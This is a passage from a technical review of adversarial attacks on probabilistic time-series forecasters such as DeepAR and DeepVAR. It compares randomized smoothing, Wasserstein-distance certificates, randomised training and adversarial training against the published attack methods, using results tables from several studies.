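An attacker may want to move a forecast's mean, one of its high percentiles or its error bars, so a certificate has to limit changes to the whole distribution. Yoon and colleagues measure these changes with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\big|\,du$$

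Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value that the clean forecast stays below with probability $u$, and $G^{-1}(u)$ is the same quantile of the attacked forecast. Suppose the clean forecast for one o'clock is a bell curve with a mean of 50 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 4. An attack that raises the mean to 53 and leaves the spread unchanged raises every quantile by 3, so the distance is 3. An attack that keeps the mean at 50 but widens the standard deviation to 6 leaves the median unchanged and raises the 84th percentile by 2. The gap averaged over all quantiles is about 1.6.

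Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster $\varepsilon$–$\eta$ robust at a given history if every perturbation smaller than $\eta$ moves the forecast for each future step by less than $\varepsilon$ in 1-Wasserstein distance. This limits many attacks at once, because that distance equals the largest change in the expected value of any statistic whose slope never exceeds one. For example, if the distance for the eighteenth hour is below 3 kilowatts, an attacker cannot shift expected consumption in that hour by 3 kilowatts, whatever target they choose.

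This protection does not cover statistics that jump, such as whether a share price reaches a set limit, because they have no maximum slope. The definition also treats each future step separately. An attacker could strengthen the correlation between the forecasts for different hours of a day, which would widen the range of plausible daily totals, without changing the distribution for any single hour.

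### How smoothing works

An ordinary DeepAR model processes the history once and draws all its sample paths from there. To smooth it, the user adds a separate noise value to each reading in the history, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then draws one sample path from the noisy history. The user repeats this 100 times, with new noise each time, and computes the mean or quantiles of the 100 paths as usual.

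The method works on any trained forecaster that can produce sample paths. It needs no retraining and no extra paths, but the network must process 100 histories instead of one. The pooled paths vary more than the original ones because they reflect both the forecaster's own randomness and the differences between the noisy histories.

### The bound

Let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast for one future step is at most $r$, and let $G_\delta$ be the same function after a perturbation $\delta$. The theorem is

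$$\limsup_{\|\delta\|_2 \to 0} \frac{W_1(G, G_\delta)}{\|\delta\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The left-hand side is the forecast's local sensitivity, meaning how far it can move per unit of perturbation when the perturbation is very small.

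The proof begins with a single value of $r$. Smoothing averages the probability of a forecast below $r$ over noisy versions of the true history. If an attacker changes the history by an amount that is small compared with $\sigma$, the new distribution of noisy histories mostly overlaps the old one, so the average changes only slightly, however erratic the forecaster is.

The average probability changes fastest when a flat boundary divides the possible histories, with all forecasts below $r$ on one side and above $r$ on the other. In that worst case, an average probability of 0.5 changes by $0.40/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation, and one of 0.9 changes by $0.18/\sigma$. The 1-Wasserstein distance also equals the area between two cumulative curves, so adding up the worst cases over all values of $r$ gives the integral.

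The integral is finite unless extreme forecasts are too likely. Yoon and colleagues show that it is finite if the forecaster's mean and variance stay within fixed limits for every possible history. Under this condition, the theorem covers normal distributions, the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with more than two degrees of freedom, and the negative binomial distribution, which is often used for whole-number sales. The bound can also be finite when the condition isn't met, as in the next example.

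### A worked example

If the smoothed forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the bound is $s/\sigma$. No other shape with the same standard deviation gives a larger bound.

The earlier forecaster predicts a mean of $0.8x$ from the latest reading $x$, with a standard deviation of 2. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the reading contributes a standard deviation of $0.8\sigma$ to the forecast, so the forecast's total standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{2^2 + (0.8\sigma)^2}$.

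| Input noise $\sigma$ | Standard deviation of the forecast | Bound on sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | none | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 16.12 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Raising the noise from 1 to 5 gives a much better certificate but doesn't change the true sensitivity. The average of $0.8(x + \text{noise})$ is still $0.8x$, so an attacker can move the mean forecast exactly as far as before.

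Smoothing improves the certificate but makes the forecast less precise. At a reading of 10, a shop that stocks the 75th percentile of the forecast would order about 9.3 units without smoothing and 11.0 with a noise level of 5, whether or not there is an attack.

### When smoothing changes the mean forecast

Smoothing can make the mean forecast more robust if the forecaster is nonlinear. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) explains that a predictor is easy to attack when nearby inputs give very different predictions, and that averaging the predictions over nearby inputs reduces those differences.

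In an extreme case, a forecaster predicts 50 kilowatts if the latest reading is below 20 and 60 kilowatts if it is above. With a noise level of 1, the smoothed mean rises gradually from 50 to 60 as the reading passes 20.

| True reading | Attacked reading | Shift without smoothing | Shift with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.95 | 20.05 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 18.5 | 21.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 18 | 19 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

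Smoothing removes nearly all of the damage when the perturbation is small compared with the noise and the reading is close to the jump. It does little against a perturbation three times as large as the noise. In the last row, it increases the damage because it spreads the effect of the jump to readings where the original forecast was flat. How much smoothing protects a real network depends on how sharply the network's forecast bends over input distances comparable to the noise.

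### Certificates for a stated budget

The theorem covers vanishingly small perturbations, but a real attacker can make larger ones. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) point out this limit in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, a paper on forecasting several series together, and prove a bound for perturbations of any size. Yoon and colleagues also have a corollary for larger perturbations, but its constant can be very large. Suppose a forecaster uses 96 readings, its mean always lies within 100 kilowatts of zero, and its standard deviation never exceeds 4 kilowatts. With a noise level of one kilowatt, even a favourable calculation gives a constant of about 2,000. The corollary would then allow a perturbation of one kilowatt to move the forecast by about 2,000 kilowatts, although the mean can't move by more than 200.

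They note that the constant can be smaller. Their proof also implies that a perturbation moves the forecast by at most $s/\sigma$ times the perturbation's size, where $s$ is the smoothed forecast's largest standard deviation at any point between the original and the altered history. Using this bound requires knowing how large an attacker could make that standard deviation.

Zhang and Frank avoid that requirement for the mean forecast. Let $C$ be the variance of the mean forecast across noisy copies of the history, $\gamma$ the length of the smoothed mean's gradient, and $R$ the attack budget. Their bound on the shift is

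$$\sqrt{C - \sigma^2\gamma^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} \;+\; R\gamma$$

For the linear forecaster, $C$ is exactly $\sigma^2\gamma^2$, so the first term disappears and the bound is $0.8R$, which is the true answer. The bound improves on $s/\sigma$ partly because $C$ leaves out the random draws from the output distribution, which don't affect the mean, but it doesn't limit changes to the error bars. The user also has to estimate $C$ and $\gamma$ from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. Zhang and Frank tested it on estimating the angle of rotated digits, where it was tighter than earlier methods. They didn't test it on time series.

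A certificate is easier to interpret for a classifier than for a forecasting model. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, describes how smoothing gives a radius around the input within which the predicted class cannot change. If the noise level is 0.5, and noisy copies of an image fall into the leading class 90% of the time and into the runner-up 10% of the time, that radius is about 0.64. A forecast has no class, so the user has to set a tolerance for how much it may change.

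*TrajRS* (2026), which forecasts pedestrians' paths, turns the problem back into a yes-or-no question by checking whether the prediction error stays within a safety threshold. It certifies either the best of the sampled paths or all of them. The error is the distance from the path the pedestrian actually took, so nobody can compute the certificate until the forecast period is over. Zhang and Frank instead measure the shift from the model's own prediction, which is available at once.

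### Relative noise in the tests

The theorem covers noise of the same size added to every reading, with the perturbation measured in the same units. In the DeepAR tests, Yoon and colleagues instead multiplied each reading by one plus a random number, to match the relative norm used for the attack budget. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 for a reading of 10 and 50 for a reading of 100.

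They argue that the theory still applies if the forecaster's input is rescaled by each reading. However, the rescaled theorem sets the noise according to the true reading, while the defender sees only the altered reading and scales the noise to that. An attacker who halves a reading therefore also halves its noise, and one who sets it to zero removes the noise. The theorem compares two noise distributions of the same width, so it doesn't strictly cover the method they tested. Adding noise to the logarithm of each reading would fit the theorem if all readings were positive.

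At $\sigma = 0.5$, multiplying by random factors also turns about 2% of the readings negative, which makes no sense for road traffic or exchange rates.

Yoon and colleagues report no numerical certificates for their models, but a rough calculation gives an idea of their size. If the smoothed forecast had a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, noise of 0.5 would give a bound of 0.4, so a relative budget of 1.0 might move the forecast by up to about 40%. With noise of 0.1, which they used on the electricity data, the same standard deviation would give a bound of 2 and allow a shift of up to about 200%.

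### Training on noisy histories

Smoothing depends on the forecaster predicting well from noisy histories. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed image classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary training doesn't prepare them for noise, and the usual remedy is to add noise to the training images. Randomised training likewise adds noise to a forecaster's training data. DeepAR learns from sliding windows, so each noisy reading serves both as an input and as a value to predict.

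Noise during training can also remove weaknesses that noise at prediction time leaves in place. For a linear forecaster with weights $w$, the average squared error on noisy inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w \cdot (x+\zeta))^2\big] = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

where $\zeta$ is the noise. The last term penalises large weights. In the earlier example of two meters that always agree, the weights are $\tfrac12 + a$ and $\tfrac12 - a$, and the penalty is $\sigma^2(\tfrac12 + 2a^2)$. Randomised training therefore pushes $a$ to zero, and an attacker can no longer gain anything by raising one reading and lowering the other. Smoothing a forecaster with $a = 3$ wouldn't help, because its average over noisy inputs is the same linear function.

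After randomised training, the forecaster has fixed weights and uses the input history unchanged. Any robustness it gains comes from being less sensitive to changes in the input, not from making the forecast unpredictable to the attacker.

### Results on four datasets

Yoon and colleagues trained DeepAR on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity consumption and M4-Daily, a collection of daily series from a forecasting competition. The forecasts covered 30 days for exchange rates, 14 days for M4-Daily and 24 hours for the other two datasets. Each forecast used a history four times its length. Training noise was 0.1 for all four datasets, and smoothing noise was 0.1 for electricity and 0.5 for the others.

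Yoon and colleagues used the attack by Dang-Nhu and colleagues, aimed at either the first or the last step of the forecast. They tried several targets and penalty weights and kept the perturbation that caused the largest error within the budget. The largest budget was 1.4 in the relative norm, enough to change each of 96 hourly readings by about 14%.

The table gives normalised deviation from the actual values at the last step, averaged over ten runs.

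| Dataset | Budget | No defence | Smoothing | Randomised training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange rates | 0.4 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Exchange rates | 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4-Daily | 0 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4-Daily | 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| M4-Daily | 1.0 | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
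| Traffic | 0 | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic | 0.4 | 0.261 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

At a budget of 1.0, smoothing alone reduced the error by 9% on exchange rates, 13% on M4-Daily and 11% on traffic. The gains on these three datasets were modest but consistent, with a statistically significant improvement in 37 of 42 comparisons across both attack targets and all seven non-zero budgets. Smoothing gave no statistically significant improvement in any of the 14 comparisons on electricity.

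The weaker smoothing noise may explain why smoothing didn't help on the electricity data at a budget of 1.0. That budget is ten times the noise level of 0.1, so the noisy histories before and after an attack would hardly overlap. But smoothing didn't help at a budget of 0.2 either, where the histories overlap as much as they do with noise of 0.5 and a budget of 1.0. The electricity model may respond almost linearly to changes of that size, which would leave little for averaging to smooth out.

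Without an attack, smoothing often made forecasts worse. On traffic, it raised the error by 34% at the first hour, from 0.146 to 0.196, and by 25% at the last. For exchange rates, the first-day error almost doubled, from 0.008 to 0.015. The higher starting error explains why the smoothed traffic model did worse than the undefended one at small attack budgets. At a budget of 0.2, an attack on the first hour added 0.074 to the undefended model's error and only 0.044 to the smoothed model's, but the smoothed model's error was still higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.220.

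Randomised training did better in most cases. With a budget of 1.0, it reduced the error at the last step by 44% on exchange rates, 42% on M4-Daily, 24% on electricity and 13% on traffic. With a budget of 0.4, the reduction on exchange rates was 77%. By contrast, training on noisy images barely helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits.

Randomised training also lowered the clean error, averaged over the whole forecast, on the three datasets for which Yoon and colleagues report it. The error fell from 0.024 to 0.018 for exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 for traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 for electricity. On the first day of the exchange-rate forecast, however, it rose from 0.008 to 0.013. Tomorrow's rate is usually close to today's, so a model trained to rely less on individual readings may lose accuracy there.

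The advantage of randomised training also disappeared under some of the strongest attacks. At an attack budget of 1.4 on the last day of M4-Daily, the model with randomised training had an error of 0.493, compared with 0.442 for the undefended model. Adding smoothing lowered the error to 0.415, but smoothing alone gave 0.392. On the first hour of traffic at the same budget, smoothing alone again had the lowest error, at 0.492, while the other three models had errors between 0.531 and 0.580.

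On every dataset except electricity, smoothing generally improved a model with randomised training at large attack budgets, and made little difference or somewhat reduced accuracy at small ones. Yoon and colleagues did not compare either method with adversarial training.

### Did the attacks target the smoothed model?

An adaptive attack would target the smoothed forecaster itself and average its gradients over noisy histories. Yoon and colleagues say in their appendix that they used 100 sample paths "from each baseline and smoothed model" to carry out the attack and make the forecasts. This suggests that they attacked each model directly, but they don't say so explicitly.

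The results leave some doubt about how much smoothing helps. When the attack targeted the first hour of traffic, the undefended model's error levelled off between 0.56 and 0.57 as the budget rose from 1.0 to 1.4, probably because the attack had reached its most distant target value. The smoothed model's error levelled off at 0.49, but a direct attack with equally distant targets should have pushed the smoothed forecast further with the extra budget.

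The perturbations may have come from the undefended model after all. Alternatively, the targets may have depended on the smoothed model's own forecasts, or 100 noisy paths may have given too rough a gradient. Athalye and colleagues also list damage that stops growing with the budget as one sign of hidden gradients.

If the attacks were direct, the gains of about 10% hold against an attacker who takes the noise into account, at least with 100 draws per gradient. If the perturbations came from the undefended model, the gains were measured only against an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing, and an adaptive attack could reduce or eliminate them. Such attacks already existed for image classifiers. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced one and used it during training to obtain stronger certificates. The doubt about the DeepAR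 tests affects the measured gains but not the proof.

### The kind of noise matters

Smoothing has had more mixed results on vehicle paths, which are also time series. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested two forecasters that a self-driving car might use to predict another vehicle's path. They averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's past path. One version added independent noise to each recorded position. The other added noise to control inputs such as acceleration and reconstructed the path from those, which gives smoother, more realistic movement.

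The table shows the average distance, in metres, between predicted and actual positions on recordings from German roundabouts. The noise level and the attack limit were both 0.25 metres.

| Forecaster and defence | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, no defence | 0.12 | 4.99 |
| Trajectron++, position noise | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Trajectron++, control noise | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| Trajectron++, control noise, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 |
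| ADAPT, no defence | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ADAPT, position noise | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| ADAPT, control noise | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ADAPT, control noise, also in training | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Smoothing greatly reduced the damage from attacks on Trajectron++, especially when the model was also trained on noisy data. But ADAPT was less accurate with position noise and no attack than it was under attack with no defence. Control noise slightly improved ADAPT's accuracy both with and without an attack. When Schumann and colleagues increased the control noise for Trajectron++ to one metre without retraining it, its error under attack rose from 2.8 metres to 10.6 metres, about twice the undefended model's error.

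The paper's conclusion that smoothing improved accuracy in all the attack experiments holds only for the best setting for each attack. Many other settings reduced accuracy. Against the strongest attack on Trajectron++ in a driving simulator, only one of six settings beat the undefended model, with an error of 2.02 metres compared with 2.06. An operator would have to choose a setting before seeing the attack. As with DeepAR, the results also overstate the benefit of smoothing if the attack's gradients were computed without accounting for it.

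The independent noise that Yoon and colleagues added to every reading resembles the position noise that harmed ADAPT. Noise that changes gradually over time might disturb a load forecaster less, but the Wasserstein bound would have to be adapted to it. Yoon and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for noise added to a transformed version of the series, such as its frequencies, if the transformation is reversible and the perturbation is measured in the same way.

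### A false new reading

Yoon and colleagues also consider a forecaster that has already made a prediction when a new, false reading arrives. They want the updated forecast to agree with the old one over the hours that both cover. Their method adds noise to the values that come after the original history, rather than to the history itself, as ordinary smoothing does.

To forecast each future hour, the method makes many noisy copies of the new reading and the mean forecasts for the hours after that reading. It draws a forecast from each copy and averages the draws. This mean is then an input to the next hour's forecast.

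This breaks the chain of random draws that makes up a DeepAR path. An unusually high draw at one hour no longer raises the next, so the draws for different hours don't combine into realistic days, and a user can't rely on them to estimate how much daily totals vary.

The guarantee limits the change in the forecast to a constant times the gap between the new reading and the model's prediction of it, but the constant in the proof grows with each hourly step because each changed forecast feeds into the next. If the sensitivity at each step were 0.5, the limit after ten steps would be about 19 times the original gap.

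In the tests, Yoon and colleagues multiplied the true new reading by factors from 0.1 to 10 and compared the updated forecast with the earlier one. The next table shows the normalised deviation from the earlier forecast, using noise of 1.0 for exchange rates and M4-Daily and 0.5 for electricity.

| Dataset | New reading | No defence | Future noise | Randomised training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
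| Exchange rates | correct | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Exchange rates | doubled | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| M4-Daily | correct | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| M4-Daily | doubled | 0.269 | 0.185 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Electricity | correct | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Electricity | doubled | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.037 | 0.041 |

When a reading was doubled, future noise reduced the disagreement by about a third on exchange rates and M4-Daily and by almost nothing on electricity. Randomised training alone reduced it by between 58% and 76%. On traffic, the disagreement fell from 0.096 to 0.094 with future noise of only 0.1, and to 0.065 with randomised training.

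The test measures consistency, not accuracy. If demand really does double because of a heatwave, the earlier forecast is out of date, and a forecaster that stays close to it will be wrong. The false readings were also simple multiples of the true ones, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a value that an attacker chose to do the most damage.

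## Does input noise still help when only a few related series are attacked?

The attacks on DeepAR all changed the history of the series whose forecast the attacker wanted to move. Many forecasters predict several related series together, such as the electricity use of ten customers, and use each history to improve the forecasts for the others. An attacker can then change the forecast for one customer by altering only other customers' histories. Liu and colleagues tested whether smoothing protects against these indirect attacks and compared it with a form of adversarial training.

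### Attacking one customer through another

The main forecaster was DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that predicts several series jointly, trained on ten series at a time. In an example, the attacker wants to change the forecast of customer 1's electricity use 24 hours ahead, but may alter only one other customer's history. The attack selects customer 5, and falsifying that customer's readings raises the error in customer 1's forecast from 0.288 to 0.390, although customer 1's own history is correct.

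Liu and colleagues also tried false readings designed to mislead an ordinary DeepAR forecast of customer 5's own use. When they gave these to DeepVAR, customer 1's error rose only to 0.322, an increase one third as large as the previous one. An efficient indirect attack has to account for how the forecaster links the two customers.

These errors are weighted quantile losses. For a quantile level $\alpha$, a forecast quantile $q_\alpha$ and an actual value $y$, the loss is

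$$\frac{2\sum\big[\alpha\max(y-q_\alpha,0)+(1-\alpha)\max(q_\alpha-y,0)\big]}{\sum|y|}$$

At the 90th percentile, a forecast that is 20 units too low has nine times the loss of one that is 20 units too high. The reported figure averages the loss over every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. If a forecast has no spread, this average equals its normalised deviation, so a forecaster that always predicts zero scores 1.

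### Choosing which series to alter

The attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)]-t\big\|^2$$

under three constraints. The perturbation must leave the target series alone, alter at most $\kappa$ of the others, and change no reading by more than $\eta$. Liu and colleagues set the target $t$ to half or twice the original forecast and reported whichever did more damage. They set $\eta$ to half of the largest reading in the history.

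That is a large budget. An attacker who used all of it on one series of 96 readings would perturb the series by at least 4.9 in the relative norm, 3.5 times the largest budget in Yoon and colleagues' tests. An operator who looked at an altered series could probably see the difference, although Liu and colleagues call their attacks imperceptible because few series change.

An attack can also be sparse in time. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit both the share of readings an attacker may alter and the size of each change. They attacked six large pretrained forecasters and found that the most recent readings were the most vulnerable, so their attacker alters only those by default.

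The hard part of Liu's problem is choosing which $\kappa$ series to attack. The deterministic attack first runs projected gradient descent on all the series, without limiting their number. It then adds up the absolute changes in each series, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals (excluding the target), and sets the other changes to zero.

This shortcut can waste much of the budget. Suppose a forecast rises by 0.4 for each unit added to series 5 and by 0.2 for each unit added to any of eight other series. The attacker wants to raise the forecast by 2 units and may change each reading by up to 5.

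| Attack | Change to series 5 | Change to each other series | Rise in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all nine series | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| The same, keeping only series 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Best attack through series 5 alone | 5.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

When only one series can be attacked, the deterministic attack still uses gradient descent to spread the change over nine series, then discards eight of them without enlarging the change to the ninth. Nine is few enough that an attacker could instead optimise an attack on each series separately and keep the best result. The deterministic attack may therefore make every model look more robust than it is when $\kappa$ is small.

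### An attacker that draws its perturbations at random

The probabilistic attack replaces the fixed perturbation with a distribution of perturbations. For each series $i$, it makes a change with probability $r_i$ and leaves the series alone otherwise. The change itself is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the attacker learns. The probabilities are

$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j\gamma_j}}$$

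where $d$ is the number of series and the $\gamma_i$ are positive numbers that the attacker also learns. The formula keeps the expected number of altered series at or below $\kappa$. The attacker optimises the distribution by gradient descent on the expected distance from the target, using reparameterised draws.

The limit on the number of altered series holds only on average. With ten series, equal probabilities and $\kappa=1$, the attack alters none of the nine permitted series in 39% of draws and two or more in 23%. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can exceed the limit less often by aiming for a smaller average.

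Learning which series to alter is also difficult. The attack alters a series when a random draw falls below a threshold that depends on $r_i$. A tiny change in $r_i$ almost never changes whether the series is selected, so the reparameterised gradient is zero, as it was for a share price reaching a set limit. Gradient descent could then improve the size and shape of the changes but not the choice of series. The software may use a smooth substitute for the threshold rule, but the published method doesn't include one.

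The probabilistic attack was usually stronger than the deterministic one on electricity. With $\kappa=1$, it raised the undefended model's error to 0.436, compared with 0.341 for the deterministic attack. The wasteful shortcut could explain this gap. Another possible reason is that some changes may have exceeded the limit $\eta$, because the published algorithm lists $\eta$ but has no step that enforces it on the random draws.

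### Smoothing several series at once

Smoothing works for DeepVAR as it does for DeepAR, except that the noise goes into all ten histories and each draw is a joint forecast. Let $G(r)$ be the probability that every series stays at or below its own threshold in a list $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ the same probability after an attack. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_r\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

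for a perturbation of any size. Unlike the single-series certificate, this limits how far probabilities can change, not how far the forecast can move. If an attack shifts 1% of the probability, the bound doesn't reveal whether that 1% now lies at 60 kilowatts or at 6,000.

The bound is also loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with ten series it is uninformative once the perturbation is longer than $0.32\sigma$. A tighter bound follows from how much the noisy histories overlap before and after the attack:

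$$\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big| \le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

This version of the bound doesn't depend on the number of series. For a perturbation of length $\sigma$, it limits the change in probability to 0.38, while the published bound gives a limit of 3.2.

Neither bound would protect the forecasts in the experiments. Liu and colleagues used relative noise of 0.1, and a full attack on a single series has a relative length of at least 4.9, or 49 noise standard deviations. The distributions of noisy histories with and without such an attack barely overlap, so smoothing cannot hide the difference between them. Limiting the attack to a few series doesn't help the defender if the attacker can make large changes to each.

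### Training against a learned attacker

The rival defence, which Liu and colleagues call mini-max, trains the forecaster and a mock attacker in turns. The mock attacker uses the same random mechanism as the probabilistic attack. In its turn, it adjusts its distribution to increase the expected squared error of the forecasts:

$$\max_{\text{attacker}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\mid x+\delta}\,\|Y-y\|^2$$

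In the forecaster's turn, the weights change to make the true future $y$ more probable given the perturbed history:

$$\max_{\text{forecaster}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\log p(y\mid x+\delta)$$

The mock attacker has no information about which series the real attacker will target or how many it will alter. In the experiments, it altered five on average.

This is adversarial training with random perturbations. Unlike in randomised training, the mock attacker learns where the noise should go and how large it should be. With either method, the finished forecaster has no random input or weights.

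### Results with DeepVAR

The four datasets covered occupancy of San Francisco traffic lanes, electricity use, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views. Each forecast covered 24 time steps, or 30 days for Wikipedia, and used a history four times as long. The attacks targeted the last step of series 1, except on traffic, where they targeted the last two steps of series 1 and 5.

Liu and colleagues compared an undefended model with randomised training (which they call data augmentation), smoothing and the learned-attacker defence. The table below gives the weighted quantile loss for each under the deterministic attack. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data, so the difference between the two middle columns is the effect of adding noise at prediction time.

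| Dataset | Series altered | No defence | Randomised training | Randomised training and smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| Traffic | 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| Traffic | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity | 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
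| Electricity | 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Electricity | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi | 0 | 1.214 | 1.214 | 1.257 | 1.045 |
| Taxi | 1 | 1.315 | 1.346 | 1.346 | 1.122 |
| Taxi | 5 | 2.032 | 2.063 | 2.012 | 1.683 |
| Taxi | 9 | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 0.243 | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 0.426 | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.168 |
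| Wikipedia | 9 | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Randomised training helped most when the attacker altered few series. On the Wikipedia data, it cut the error by two-thirds when the attacker altered one series. On the electricity data, it no longer helped when the attacker altered seven. Smoothing added little to randomised training. In 18 of the 20 comparisons under this attack, including those with three and seven altered series, smoothing changed the error by less than 5%.

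With nine altered series, the learned-attacker defence had the lowest error on every dataset. On traffic, its error was 58% lower than the undefended model's. But without an attack, its error was 20% higher than the smoothed model's on traffic and nearly three times as high on Wikipedia. An operator who expected attacks to be rare might reasonably choose one of the noise-based defences for Wikipedia.

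The taxi results are hard to use. Every model scored above 1 without any attack, so all of them were worse than a forecast of zero.

Under the probabilistic attack, the results were more erratic.

| Dataset | Average limit on series altered | No defence | Randomised training | Randomised training and smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
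| Traffic | 9 | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Taxi | 1 | 1.460 | 1.354 | 1.351 | 1.153 |
| Taxi | 9 | 2.482 | 2.116 | 2.240 | 1.492 |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 0.326 | 0.165 | 0.198 | 0.183 |
| Wikipedia | 9 | 0.846 | 0.514 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

Across both attacks, all four datasets and all five limits, smoothing beat randomised training alone in 24 of 40 comparisons, lost in 15 and tied in one. On the Wikipedia dataset with a limit of nine, it nearly halved the error that remained after randomised training, but on the electricity dataset with a limit of seven, it raised that error by 22%.

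Some of this variation must come from the attack or the measurement. An attacker allowed to alter more series can leave the extra ones alone, so a higher limit should never reduce the damage. Yet the learned-attacker model's error on electricity fell from 0.808 with a limit of three to 0.527 with a limit of five. The reported spreads are also large. In the Wikipedia comparison that favoured smoothing most, the difference between the two methods was 0.240, while the spreads were 0.220 for randomised training and 0.151 for smoothing.

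### More noise and other error measures

Liu and colleagues repeated the deterministic electricity test with more noise. At a noise level of 0.3, smoothing cut the error that remained after randomised training by 4% to 11% when the attacker altered three or more series. With nine altered series, the smoothed model had an error of 0.734, slightly lower than the learned-attacker model's 0.750. But its error without an attack was 0.305, compared with 0.218 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.285 with no defence. No single noise level was best against every number of altered series.

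The learned-attacker defence also looks worse when measured by the average percentage error of the mean forecast. With nine altered electricity series, that error was 125% for the learned-attacker model and 101% for the undefended one. The learned-attacker model had the highest error of the four models whenever the deterministic attack altered three or more series. This may be because training taught it to widen its predictive distribution. Quantile loss rewards a wide distribution that covers the true value, even if the attacker has moved the mean a long way.

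The same model did much better on this measure against the probabilistic attack, which resembles the one used in training. When the attack was limited to five series, the model's percentage error was 70%, compared with 121% for the undefended model. Its robustness may not extend far beyond the kind of attack it was trained against.

### Did the attacker know about the smoothing?

Liu and colleagues don't say whether their attacks averaged gradients over the smoothing noise. Both algorithms start from a trained forecaster and have no step that draws smoothing noise. They may therefore have computed the perturbations using the forecaster without its noise, in which case the tests were not adaptive.

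This doubt mostly affects the cases where smoothing did well. Smoothing had only a small effect under the deterministic attack, so it added little against an informed attacker or, if the attacks ignored the noise, even under conditions that favoured it. The large gain on Wikipedia needs to be tested against a new adaptive attack before anyone can rely on it.

### A forecaster with no random output

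In another traffic test, Liu and colleagues used Informer, a transformer that predicts a single number for each future step, so any randomness in its forecasts came from the smoothing. The table gives the mean squared error under the deterministic attack.

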